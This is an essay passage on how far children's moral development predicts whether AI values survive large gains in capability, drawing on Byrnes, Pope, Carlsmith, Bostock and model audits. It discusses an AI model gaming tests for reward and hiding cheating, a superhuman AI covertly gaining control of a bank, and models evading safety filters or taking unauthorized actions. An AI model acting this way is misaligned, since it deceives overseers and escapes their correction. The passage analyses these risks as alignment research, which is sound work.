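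A critic in another online debate answered that if one simple reward function can produce human values, many others probably can too, because the child learns most of the detail from experience. Byrnes replied with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its reward function is very simple, but if you reverse the rewards for winning and losing, it becomes very good at losing. The critic thought this example unrepresentative, and reversing the reward is the most extreme change one could make, so it doesn't show that small errors would be disastrous. But small errors aren't necessarily harmless just because the function is simple. A phone number fails if one digit is wrong, while directions to a large city still work if they are only roughly right. Neither side showed which of these a reward function for kindness is more like.

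Byrnes also argues that learning to predict text is unlike the way children learn. Children imitate other people only when they want to, whereas a language model fresh from pretraining imitates automatically. In an exchange about raising an AI in a loving family, he imagined a system that learns by predicting the next moment of a video of the household. When the mother says "How are", the system finishes her question instead of waiting to answer it. Unlike a child, who says she is hungry when she feels hungry, the system would learn to ignore any internal hunger signal its makers gave it, because the signal wouldn't help it predict what other people will say.

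A model doesn't need to feel hunger or shame to learn what they do to people. Human text is full of people who comfort a friend, regret a lie or forgive a brother, so it records the effects of human drives in far more lives than any child could observe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that pretraining on human material forces a model to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. Pope adds that it is easier to give a model aims that many people in its training text already act on. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* also cautions that a system can know what honesty is without wanting to be honest.

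Developers then try to supply motivation by rewarding answers that people prefer. Byrnes says this reward approximates adult preferences, which come from inborn drives and a lifetime of experience. Laughter, for example, may start from hormones and signals deep in the brain, but the people who rate a model's jokes teach it an adult sense of humour. He might agree that the reward captures adult preferences well. He also finds many of Pope and Belrose's optimistic claims plausible for AI trained like the language models of the time, but he expects the most powerful AI to learn in a more brain-like way.

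A model might acquire the behaviour that human drives produce without acquiring the drives. This could be enough until circumstances change. Suppose a kind woman moves to a country where people find open offers of help insulting. Her offers upset her neighbours, their reaction upsets her, and her drives lead her to find quieter ways to help. A model that had learned only the habit of offering help would keep offending people, while one that had learned to care about their feelings could adjust as she did. Human text also contains examples of people caring and adjusting in this way, but it is hard to tell from ordinary conversations which kind of model a developer has made.

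Byrnes has since sketched how the human reward system might work. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes a "Sympathy Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and an "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend or an idol approves of you. According to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, the Approval Reward probably acts thousands of times a day, even when nobody else is around.

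If that is right, counting only parents' corrections badly underestimates the feedback a child receives. Hoffman's figure of 15,000 corrections a year comes to 120,000 between the ages of two and ten. Even 1,000 inner signals of approval or disapproval a day would come to 2.9 million over the same eight years, twice the 1.4 million human judgments that Meta collected for Llama 2. The inner signals also reach the child while she is deciding what to do, and they cover behaviour her parents never see.

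A developer can't get the same effect by pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, and wouldn't mind breaking them in secret. He thinks no one has yet worked out what code would produce good motives. Even a perfect copy of the human drives might have different results in an AI, because those drives have only ever worked in human bodies and cultures, and at human speed.

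### Learning beyond what the teachers know

Byrnes divides autonomous learning into producing ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them, so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. He gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has taught them anything.

The hard part is selection. AlphaZero could learn chess by itself because its program recognized checkmate perfectly, and an AI can learn to prove theorems with software that checks each proof. Law, business and moral philosophy have no such checker, so people in those fields rely partly on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Pope had similarly said that a learner can improve by itself if it is better at judging its own work than at producing it. Byrnes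 adds that discernment can improve without an outside source of right answers, as it does in people who spend years thinking about mathematics.

In early 2025, Byrnes claimed that no publicly available AI had all three ingredients to any significant degree. He didn't deny that models could judge ideas, but he thought they lacked a way to make their judgments last. A person who realizes that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and scientists leave discredited ideas out of the next textbook. A model could correct itself only within its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, unless developers trained it again. Byrnes warned, half joking, that his claim might already be out of date.

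The systems of late 2026 have made the claim harder to defend, though not clearly false. Models produce plenty of ideas, and their scores in research-level mathematics show that they can pick out the good ones where a computer can check the answer. METR found that they are weaker at work that needs judgment. Accumulation has improved mainly through better software around the model. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games when it had features that help it manage its working information. That suggests a lot depends on how well a model can keep track of what it has just found out. But the model doesn't learn this information permanently. For permanent gains, developers still train a new model, with AI doing more of the work and people directing it.

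Children do all three things too. Many say "goed" for a while, a word they worked out for themselves, and then drop it but keep the rule for other verbs. Baker and colleagues describe a model of learning in which the brain tries different circuits for a task, selects those that work best, and then strengthens them and prunes the rest. This looks very similar to Byrnes's list, although it concerns how a brain learns a skill, not whether the skill is new to the world.

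Most of what children learn is already known to other people. It took people thousands of years to develop the mathematics that a pupil now learns in about twelve years. She doesn't have to invent negative numbers, because a teacher explains them and marks her answers. Small children are also much better than chimpanzees at learning from others. If a class of ten-year-olds spent a month in the mathematicians' building, they would probably invent almost no mathematics that adults don't already know.

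Schooling mostly consists of absorbing what other people already know, so it has more in common with pretraining than with autonomous learning. Pope similarly says that people pass on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals, and that language models resemble people in this. Parents benefit greatly from knowing much of what their children will learn. They can prepare a daughter for alcohol, debt and flattery because they have dealt with all three. If an AI starts working out things that no person knows, its overseers can't prepare it in the same way, and ordinary childhoods provide hardly any evidence about whether its values would hold up.

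### Whether values or abilities come first

In a child, values and abilities develop together. She learns not to bite at an age when biting is about the most harm she can do. Later she gets scissors, pocket money and a driving licence, each with rules and someone who watches how she uses it. The match isn't perfect, because the prefrontal cortex matures later than almost any other part of the brain, and teenagers get adult strength and new desires before adult self-control. But by then they have practised living with other people for more than ten years.

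A language model usually has many of its abilities before anyone corrects its conduct. Byrnes thinks it also has most of its behavioural tendencies by then, because they come from pretraining and training on human feedback only adjusts them. The pretraining text was written by both cruel and kind people, and the model picks up tendencies from all of them, so the later training chooses among these. Pope mentions researchers who had begun to use human preferences throughout training instead of only at the end, which would bring the timing of correction closer to a child's.

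If a child's values hold because she understood cruelty before she could do much harm, the usual order of training may suit an AI fairly well, since it also learns the concept before the dangerous skills. If her values hold because her drives and her parents corrected her while each ability was still weak, that order is much worse for the AI, because its abilities are already there when correction starts.

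Developers can also add abilities after they have worked on a model's values. Suppose a developer trains a model to be honest and then gives it 10,000 programming tasks that a computer marks. On 300 of them, the easiest way to pass is to alter the test. Each time the model does so, it gets the full reward, so reinforcement learning unintentionally strengthens cheating along with programming. If the developer instead trains the model to be honest last, that training has to undo the cheating and may only teach the model to hide it.

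A teenager who works on commission may also find that she earns more by misleading customers. But she may feel bad when an old man hands over his savings, and she may not want her friends to find out how she earns her money. She learns from those feelings as well as from the commission. The model learns only from the reward its developer wrote, unless its earlier training made it reluctant to cheat even once. The developer could also reward honesty during the programming tasks, but that requires a way to detect the 300 cases in which the model cheated.

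## What follows from human growth stopping within the human range

Children grow up to a level of ability that billions of people have already reached, but nobody has ever reached the level of a superhuman AI. This would be true even if the two gains were the same size. If a child gains 45 points on the Woodcock-Johnson scale between age five and her mid-twenties, she ends up about level with other adults. An AI that started level with an average adult and gained the same 45 points would end up above almost everyone alive.

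We only need to know who is ahead to decide whether an AI has passed the people around it, so the lack of a common scale for measuring children and AI models matters less here. But an AI may pass people in some abilities long before it passes them in others.

A child gets several advantages because her growth stops within the human range. Her inborn drives come from ancestors who lived and reproduced as adults. She grows up among adults she can copy, and other people can still understand and restrain her once she is an adult. A superhuman AI might lack all of these, though it might not need them.

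### Natural selection has already worked on adults

If inborn drives help keep a person's values steady, it matters how those drives work in someone with adult abilities. This suggests an argument against extending the developmental analogy past the human range:

1. A child's inborn drives help keep her values steady as she grows.
2. Natural selection shaped those drives partly through their effects on adults, over many generations.
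3. No such process has acted on superhuman AI.
4. So the steadiness of a child's values up to adulthood is weak evidence that an AI's values would hold above the human range.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose an inherited drive makes toddlers more appealing to their caregivers, so that carriers are 2 percent more likely to survive childhood. The same drive makes adults so violent that their groups expel them, and they have 10 percent fewer children. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then falls each generation to 0.918 (1.02 × 0.90) of its previous value. After 50 generations, about 1,250 years, it is about 1.4 percent of its starting value.

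Now suppose the violence would appear only in a person far more capable than anyone who has ever lived. The violence then never occurs, so the ratio grows by 2 percent a generation and reaches about 2.7 times its starting value after 50 generations. Natural selection can therefore spread drives that would go wrong above adult human ability, even though it removes those that go wrong at that level.

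The second premise also requires that selection can shape a newborn according to what she will do after years of learning. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated something like this with small neural networks. They trained each network briefly on a task, then scored it. The best scorers' offspring inherited, with random changes, the weights their parents had before training, so nothing the parents had learned was passed on.

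On one task, balancing a pole, 2,000 generations of this selection produced networks that did no better than untrained ones, keeping the pole up for only a few time steps, compared with 1,000 for fully trained networks. On another task, matching items such as animals and plants with their attributes, the selected networks also performed poorly before training, but they needed only 148 rounds of training to reach the required standard, while unselected networks needed 1,597. A starting state can therefore be well suited to later learning even if initial performance is poor, and the same could be true of a baby's drives.

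In its assessment, the journal called the evidence incomplete and questioned how much the models differ from earlier ones. Midler and Vazquez also measured how fast networks learned, which is very different from whether values last. They found the advantage on the task scored during selection, so their result gives no reason to expect a similar advantage on harder tasks that were not scored.

An obvious objection to the argument is that natural selection favoured reproduction, not goodness, and gave people jealousy and a taste for dominance as well as affection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich discuss Dan Hendrycks's warning that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection and acquire such instincts. Human Progress's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* answers such worries by arguing that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. If so,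 an AI may be safer because blind selection did not shape it.

This is a good point about which values an AI is likely to have, but it is less relevant to whether those values last. To raise children in a human group, an adult has to stay attached to them and keep some allies, and both are part of ordinary decency. Natural selection has tested those attachments in people with adult abilities. It probably had less effect on how adults treat strangers or animals, so the argument gives less reason to expect stable values there. Even an AI with no wish to dominate anyone might lack attachments that have been tested in a similar way.

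Like contraception, sperm and egg donation shows how limited the trial was. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that donation gave people a chance to have hundreds of offspring. Hardly anyone queued to donate, although people will form long queues for a video game.

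*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* offers a different reading of such facts, in which selection gave people drives that make the number of children they choose to have depend on their circumstances. These drives lead to small families in forager-like conditions and larger ones in farmer-like conditions, and they still work as they always did. On either reading, people kept their drives when their options changed, but the drives led to different results. An AI's motives could likewise stay the same and lead to results its developers never intended.

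Developers can also test each model, change the training and try again, instead of waiting for natural selection. Dog breeders have long done something similar by refusing to breed from aggressive animals, and the Human Progress article credits this for the friendliness of most breeds. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the same website as the passage on sperm donation, replies that developers are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. They can reward good behaviour without knowing which drives produce it.

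That reply also applies to dog breeders, who know nothing about the circuits in a dog's brain and still get gentle dogs. But breeders are much more capable than dogs, and an aggressive dog can't pretend to be gentle for years to be allowed to breed. Natural selection could also continue after failures, because a man with disastrous drives might ruin his village while the rest of the species survived. If one failure by a superhuman AI could be irreparable, developers can't find out which drives work by letting the bad ones fail.

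Exceptionally able people partly test the argument. If ability follows a bell curve, the most able person in a million is nearly as far above the average adult as the average adult is above a five-year-old. Such people have always been too rare for natural selection to shape drives specifically for them. If their early values last about as well as other people's, human drives can keep working in people somewhat more able than the adults who passed those drives on. That would weaken the argument, although even a genius needs other people's cooperation.

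### Whether an AI needs examples to grow towards

A girl who wants to be kind can watch kind adults, and she may see an aunt refuse a bribe years before anyone offers her one. A language model also learns from accounts of people, some of them very able, but its training text contains no record of a real superhuman mind.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why examples might strongly affect a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, from real people to fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. On this view, the model treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

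When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people, presumably because someone who sabotages code is likely to be malicious. This did not happen when the user explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising her for playing a bully in a school play.

Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts this account for the sake of argument but argues that it still won't make artificial superintelligence (ASI) safe. To become superintelligent, a model would have to form concepts that no character in its training text ever had, then work out what its kind assistant character would do with them. To show how little the old examples would help, Bostock asks what a virtuous character from 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge".

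The model would produce some answer, but people who made themselves superintelligent by a method they approved of would extend their values through a different process. Bostock sees no reason for the two results to match, and thinks human values are so complex that a mismatch would be fatal.

Bostock's comparison is with adults who enhance themselves, but a similar argument applies to children. A child keeps her values as she grows up partly because she can see how capable adults apply them. An AI that passes the human range has no such guide, so it has to extrapolate from the examples it has seen. Many extrapolations fit those examples, but only some preserve the values its developers wanted.

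Children may depend on examples less than this suggests. A girl who becomes the best surgeon in her country has no better surgeon there to copy, and that doesn't make her cruel. But she knows many adults nearly as able as she is, and other people have already faced most of the moral choices she makes.

One reader of Bostock's post objected that a model wouldn't suddenly notice that it was superintelligent and start guessing how a superintelligence behaves. The motives that training had strengthened would mostly persist, just as a person doesn't choose new values on her eighteenth birthday. If the model later behaved badly, it would be because it had been misaligned all along and had only then become powerful enough to show it.

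A defender of Bostock's argument described how training might displace the human characters. In this example, a model usually reasons at about the level of someone with an IQ of 160, but by chance some of its attempts are closer to 120 and others closer to 200. The parts of the network that learned to predict human writers are most active in the weaker attempts, because there are many writers at 120 and practically none at 200. Rewarding the stronger attempts therefore weakens those parts.

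The first reader agreed that something like this happens, but thought rewards would also strengthen human traits such as concentration. The reader expected that most of the new skills would concern the problem at hand, and that the model would use them for whatever goal the user set. The reader worried more that rewarding relentless reasoning might make the model resemble the single-minded machines of science fiction.

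Someone else objected that a more capable mind can reinterpret what it has learned. A good man who believes that goodness means obeying God might become more intelligent, lose his faith and drop the rules he had followed only for God's sake. But he would probably still love his children, because he never loved them only for God's sake. Motives that an AI holds for their own sake therefore seem more likely to last than those that depend on a belief it may later reject.

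It is also uncertain how far Marks and colleagues' account will apply to later models. They expect that much more training after pretraining could teach a model to pursue goals in ways that don't come from any character. This training grew substantially during 2025, and they hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful. But an essay on LessWrong (2026) describes the personalities of newer assistants as increasingly incoherent.

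Another reader pointed out that superintelligent minds do appear in training text, because novelists invent them. The machines in Iain Banks's Culture novels are kind, funny and far more intelligent than people. The answer was that human authors wrote everything those machines say, just as a wise king in a six-year-old's story makes the decisions a six-year-old thinks are wise.

A model can still learn attitudes from fiction, even if it can't learn what a superintelligence would know. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of good AI behaviour to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of bad AI behaviour made it behave worse. They recommend stories about admirable AIs, particularly for traits that human characters rarely need, such as comfort with being switched off.

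Records of earlier AI models also enter the training text of later ones, so each generation could learn from examples set by models only slightly less capable than itself. This is closer to a child's situation than Bostock allows. It works only if the earlier models set a good example, and people would need to be able to tell whether they did.

The objection most relevant to the human range came from a reader who argued that people who enhanced their own minds, like an AI, would know of no kind superintelligent person to imitate. The reader thought that selecting embryos for intelligence was fairly safe but could raise it only to a limited extent, while augmenting adult brains might cause problems similar to those of training an AI. If that is right, the lack of examples is a problem for any mind that goes beyond the human range, whether it began as a child or as a computer program.

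Bostock describes a way for people to become more intelligent that might be safe. They take an intelligence-enhancing drug, compare their thoughts with their old diaries, ask their friends whether they have changed, and stop taking the drug to see whether they still agree with their smarter selves. These steps all rely on checks by other people or by the person's earlier self, and none uses an example of a good superintelligence. Developers could keep old versions of a model and use them to evaluate the new one, which is a little like using the diaries, but an old version might be unable to follow what the new one was doing.

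A more modest proposal is for developers to aim for AIs that match human safety researchers, a role with plenty of human examples, and then have them work out how to make more capable systems safe. This would avoid the problem for a while, since no AI would have to extrapolate far by itself. But the AI researchers would be responsible for the later steps, so a great deal would depend on whether their own values are right.

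### Outgrowing parents and outgrowing everyone

Suppose a 25-year-old accountant manages her parents' savings of £60,000. Her parents don't understand the statements she shows them, so she could move some of the money into her own account and invent an explanation. But the bank keeps records that thousands of other accountants can read. Her brother could hire one of them to check, and if she had stolen money, she could lose her licence and go to prison. She also had practice with small temptations when she was younger, such as her mother's purse and the cash drawer at a weekend job, when adults could easily find out what she had done.

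Now suppose the savings are in a pension fund run by an AI that is better at finance than any person, but that never had the chance to take control of a bank during its training. It makes 10,000 contracts a day. Auditors can check the sums in each one, but they can't work out whether the contracts together give the AI control of a bank. No human expert understands its plans well enough to explain them to the police, and by the time the effects are obvious, the AI may be able to prevent anyone from undoing them.

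The argument from equality can be put in three premises:

1. Adults mostly meet temptations that other people can understand, detect and resist.
2. An AI that is more capable than everyone overseeing it would meet opportunities for harm that they couldn't detect or resist.
3. Its overseers can't safely give it those opportunities beforehand to see what it does.

If all three are true, we can infer little about how such an AI would behave from the fact that adults mostly keep behaving decently. Correction and limited power may explain much of an adult's good conduct, and both would be weaker or absent for the AI.

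Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* describes this problem in terms of safe and dangerous inputs. An input is dangerous if it gives the AI a real option to go against its overseers and succeed, and safe if developers can use it for training and testing without that risk. Developers therefore have to get good behaviour on dangerous inputs by training and testing only on safe ones. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes", because nobody can try again after an AI has taken control. The purse and the cash drawer were safe inputs for the accountant, while the contracts that could give control of a bank are a dangerous input for the AI.

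Carlsmith doesn't think this problem is necessarily hard by itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had one. But he has good reasons for this confidence that don't apply to a new AI. People have known huge numbers of friends, so we have a fair idea of how often friends turn murderous. Bob also has the same kind of brain and much the same upbringing as other people. And if Carlsmith were wrong, the rest of society could still arrest Bob.

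Having many adults also protects people in a way that having many copies of one model doesn't. Suppose one adult in 1,000 would do serious harm if sure of getting away with it. Among a million adults, about 1,000 would do it, and the other 999,000 could resist them. Now suppose a developer runs a million copies of a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one that would do the same. The expected number of dangerous agents is still 1,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million. The copies may behave differently in different situations, but they can't provide the independent judgment of a million separately raised adults.

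Testing also becomes harder as ability grows. Carlsmith notes that if an AI is persuasive enough, even a long conversation with it may be dangerous, and if it is good enough at hacking, it may be dangerous to run on an ordinary secure computer. Fewer situations are therefore safe enough to use as tests. For a child, the number of safe tests increases for a while. Her parents can trust her with more dangerous things as she gets older, because society could still respond to even her worst mistake with a car.

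The AI may also be trying to pass the tests without having the values they measure. A teenager can do this too, but she has to fool several adults who have known her for years and were once teenagers.

Carlsmith replies to the pessimists that an AI's motives need to lead to safe behaviour only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every one that someone could imagine. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he compares this with an image classifier, which may be reliable enough for everyday use even if someone can make it misread a picture with changes that wouldn't fool a person. Similarly, an AI might have strange motives and still refuse to deceive its overseers or seize power. It would need to reject harmful actions reliably, but its idea of a perfect world wouldn't have to match ours.

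This greatly reduces what developers have to achieve, and it fits what we expect of people. The accountant doesn't need a correct theory of justice to leave her parents' money alone. But an AI faces more of the situations that matter as it becomes more capable. Suppose it behaves safely in 99.99 percent of dangerous situations. The chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent if it meets 100 of them (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰), but failure is almost certain if it meets 100,000.

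This calculation assumes that each situation is a separate gamble, which is too pessimistic for an AI that firmly refuses a whole class of actions. Bob, for example, doesn't decide again each day whether to kill his friend. But Carlsmith also discusses AIs that have long-term goals and look for plans that their rules happen not to forbid. Someone who never lies can still mislead people with carefully chosen truths, and a more capable AI would find more such loopholes.

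Developers can also experiment much more freely than parents or employers. They can give a model an enormous range of safe inputs, changing one detail at a time to see how its behaviour changes. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AIs will soon undergo much more behavioural testing than even people in positions that require great trust. He also thinks the fairest comparison for a smarter-than-human AI is with smarter-than-human people, and nobody has experience of deciding whether to trust such people.

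He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that strange motives could be safe enough, especially at moderate levels of ability. But he says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power when they have strange drives "seems extremely dangerous", and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at the idea of having to try it. If people end up in that position with early systems, he wants them to get out of it quickly.

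An AI could still have equals among other AIs. Several developers might build systems of similar ability that could understand one another's plans and warn people about harmful ones. These systems would resemble the accountant's profession more than a million copies of one model would. Accountants check one another well partly because they grew up in different families and would gain little from helping a stranger steal. AI models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they might share the same faults. They might also gain more from working together than from reporting one another.

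## What larger gains show: human civilization and recent AI models

A child's growth stops within the human range, so it can't show what happens to values when a learner becomes far more capable than anything its makers had seen. Two other cases come closer to showing this. Over about 100,000 years, humans became vastly more powerful with nearly the same brains. In the last few years, AI models have overtaken human experts in some fields while their developers kept testing how they behave.

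### The story of Ev

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes tells the first case as a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to be good at passing on their genes. He prefers this comparison to natural selection because Ev works more like an AI developer. She designs a learning method and a set of drives, and each person then learns from experience.

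Ev has a sensible reason for every drive. She doesn't want people to get injured, so she makes injury painful. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and makes triggering it pleasant, especially when they are hungry. She tests her design on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it until they behave as she hoped, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

Some of what she finds on her return would please her. People still avoid pain, eat when they are hungry, like sweet things and want sex. Most still want children and care for the ones they have. Byrnes adds that our most cherished values come from social drives, which still centre on other flesh-and-blood people.

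If evolution were a human designer, other things people do would astonish her. They change the parts of her design they dislike, taking hormonal contraceptives to prevent pregnancy, Ozempic to curb hunger, and Adderall to improve attention. They satisfy a drive to explore by playing video games indoors. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the exact design of a tattoo.

Most of this could happen without any change in the drives. Suppose 90 percent of the sweet things in Ev's Africa are good for whoever eats them, but only 20 percent of those in a modern supermarket are. Someone with the same taste buds who eats whatever tastes sweet now serves Ev's purpose 20 percent of the time instead of 90.

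Byrnes sees a trend in these changes toward things that satisfy human drives more directly than anything Ev knew about, such as ice cream, television, social media and fentanyl. An individual doesn't have to follow the trend, and Byrnes says he doesn't want to take cocaine. The trend appears across a whole culture over many generations of new technology, so we wouldn't expect to see much of it in one childhood.

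Kindness may also have lasted partly because nobody has invented a good substitute for other people. Byrnes worries that artificial friends with charming faces and voices could compete with real people for friendship, love and approval. If the artificial friends won, our social drives would still work but would no longer lead us to look after one another.

It is hard to say whether Ev's plan worked. In most countries, women have fewer than the roughly 2.1 children each needed to keep the population steady. But Byrnes also summarizes a more cheerful view, held by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, that Ev should be fairly satisfied. People haven't died out, they mostly still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. There are about 8 billion humans, compared with at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

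Byrnes answers that the story doesn't settle what Ev wanted. If future medicine replaces DNA with a cancer-proof molecule, she might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she cared about DNA in particular, and the question may never have occurred to her. AI developers could have the same difficulty, because their intentions don't cover options nobody has thought of. After a large enough gain in capability, it may be unclear whether an AI still has the values they intended.

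### Whether civilization counts as one learner

Pope's objection to the natural selection example also applies to the history of human civilization. Each generation consists of new learners, so there is no single learner whose values we could compare before and after going from weak to powerful.

Pope also thinks human power grew suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass on much of what they knew, knowledge piled up quickly. AI developers don't throw away each round of learning, so he doesn't expect a similar leap.

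He argues that human history is evidence of a general tendency for skill to outrun values only if that history would have been less likely without the tendency. Suppose the tendency would make the human outcome certain, and you start out 30 percent confident that the tendency exists. If the peculiarities of evolution alone would also make the outcome certain, you should remain 30 percent confident. If they would make it only 50 percent likely, your confidence should rise to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46 percent.

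So a lot depends on why human power grew, and the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks we don't understand that well enough. Animals had ways to pass on learning long before human culture. In some regions of a monkey's cortex, about a tenth of the nerve cells respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which should help the young copy their parents. If animals could already learn from each other, the ability to pass on more may not be what made humans powerful. Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have started a second kind of evolution, in which ideas competed across many brains and outlived them.

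He imagines a fantasy world in which anyone who recites the right string of 128 bits can cast a powerful spell. A species there could be very good at passing on information but gain nothing from it until somebody found the string. If human culture began with a lucky discovery like that, we can't rule out a similar surprise in AI.

One reader replied that without language, animals can't pass on general knowledge. Kulveit answered that language is the kind of discovery that can arrive suddenly. Small children are far better than chimpanzees at learning from a demonstration, which seems to fit Pope's account, but Kulveit warned against inferring causes from differences between the species today. Whatever started human culture, thousands of generations of living with it would have favoured good learners.

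The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts for the sake of argument that each generation learns afresh, but doesn't find it reassuring. He argues that new AI models are also new learners, which developers train on new data with new methods. If a learner's values depend heavily on its data and training methods, changing these for each model seems risky. Pope replied by asking where else a system's values could come from, since developers influence a model only through the data and training they choose.

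I think Pope's objection holds for gains within a single training run, where one learner continues throughout and human generations are a poor comparison. But I think Mowshowitz's worry applies to gains made when a developer replaces one model with another, because the new model is much more like a new generation than a growing child.

We could also treat culture itself as the learner, since it continued through the whole period. In that case, the learner's values changed a great deal. Many societies once took slavery for granted, and most people now find it abhorrent. Nearly everyone considers this an improvement, but a slaveholder who wanted his descendants to share his values would have been disappointed.

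Humanity gained much more power through civilization than a child gains by growing up, and it did so without supervision from anyone more capable. Parents kept loving their children after people invented agriculture, antibiotics and nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that drives can keep working when the available options change drastically.

However, each newborn started with nearly the same drives as Ev's first people, so changes in one generation's values didn't build up in the drives of the next. An AI that kept adjusting its own weights would have no such fresh start, so changes in its values could build up. Power also grew for almost everyone at once. Someone with a car and a telephone can do far more than a hunter-gatherer could, but so can the neighbours and the police. No one person became more powerful than everyone else put together, so most people still had the same reasons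 to get on with one another.

Developers can supervise their AIs, which gives them an advantage over Ev, who stayed away for 100,000 years. AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that values may carry over to new abilities quite easily, since people usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Byrnes says, for example, that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. An AI that had learned his preferences could apply them to abilities nobody has yet.

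Byrnes agrees that close supervision would make a big difference, but doubts that people can keep it up once an AI develops new ideas faster than they can follow. He also doubts that testing beforehand can give us much confidence. He has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can observe his own mind, but still has very little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that Ev gave people only a few crude drives, while language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and thousands of philosophy books. Byrnes replied that this may help, but that we can't find out whether it does by watching models that don't yet do open-ended autonomous learning.

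### How successive models have behaved

Even if Byrnes is right, we can still ask whether AI models have behaved worse as they overtook experts in fields such as mathematics. In 2025, Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in simulated situations and found none of them egregiously misaligned, although every model did something concerning.

Anthropic also runs an automated behavioural audit on its new models, in which another AI investigates each model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, though Anthropic noticed some increases. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026, improved on essentially every measure of safety. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the results, it scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and 1.05 for cooperating with misuse, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

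The trend continued in July, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 called it the company's most aligned model to date in this audit. A system card is the report on abilities and safety that a developer publishes with a new model. But Anthropic's estimates of the risk from misalignment went up over the same period:

| Model | Behaviour in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
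|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About as good as Opus 4.5, with some increases in misaligned behaviour | Lower than for Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Best so far, by a significant margin | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Best so far in the behavioural audit | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (early September 2026) | Mixed results on standard safety tests, compared with Mythos 5 | Low |
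| Claude Opus 5.5 (late September 2026) | Broadly similar to Opus 5 on standard safety tests | Low |

A model can behave better than earlier models and still pose more risk, because risk depends on how much damage a failure does as well as on how often failures happen. *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview results, reports that Anthropic thought its best-aligned model so far was probably also its riskiest in this respect.

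Suppose an older model takes a harmful action in one task out of 10,000, and each one costs £100. The average cost is a penny per task. A newer model does so in one task out of 50,000, but people trust it with bigger jobs, so each harmful action costs £2,000. The average cost rises to four pence per task, even though the model misbehaves a fifth as often. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, adds that people watch a more capable model less closely. A teenager with a car can also do more damage and is watched less closely, but the damage she could do stops growing once she is an adult.

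The change from "very low" to "low" had a different cause. In the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it became less certain after learning how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. During 2026, AI models from more than one developer took unauthorized actions, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases, which the company considers less severe. Anthropic may have been too confident before, so the new rating doesn't necessarily mean that the later models had worse values than the earlier ones.

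Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It also helped most often with legitimate security work, so it may have been more willing to help with everything. The audit scores for earlier models don't show a steady improvement that we can assume will continue.

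Anthropic also monitored how Opus 5 behaved when staff used it. The model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service illegitimately. This happened in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (pieces of model output), so 10 million completions could include almost 1,000 such attempts. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. That is reassuring about its motives, but the attempts could still cause harm.

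OpenAI's models have improved on some measures too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues scored them on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to correction). Overall scores rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. But corrigibility remained a relative weakness, which matters because overseers depend on it to fix problems with the other traits. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT 5.5* that the model's alignment seemed similar to that of earlier ones.

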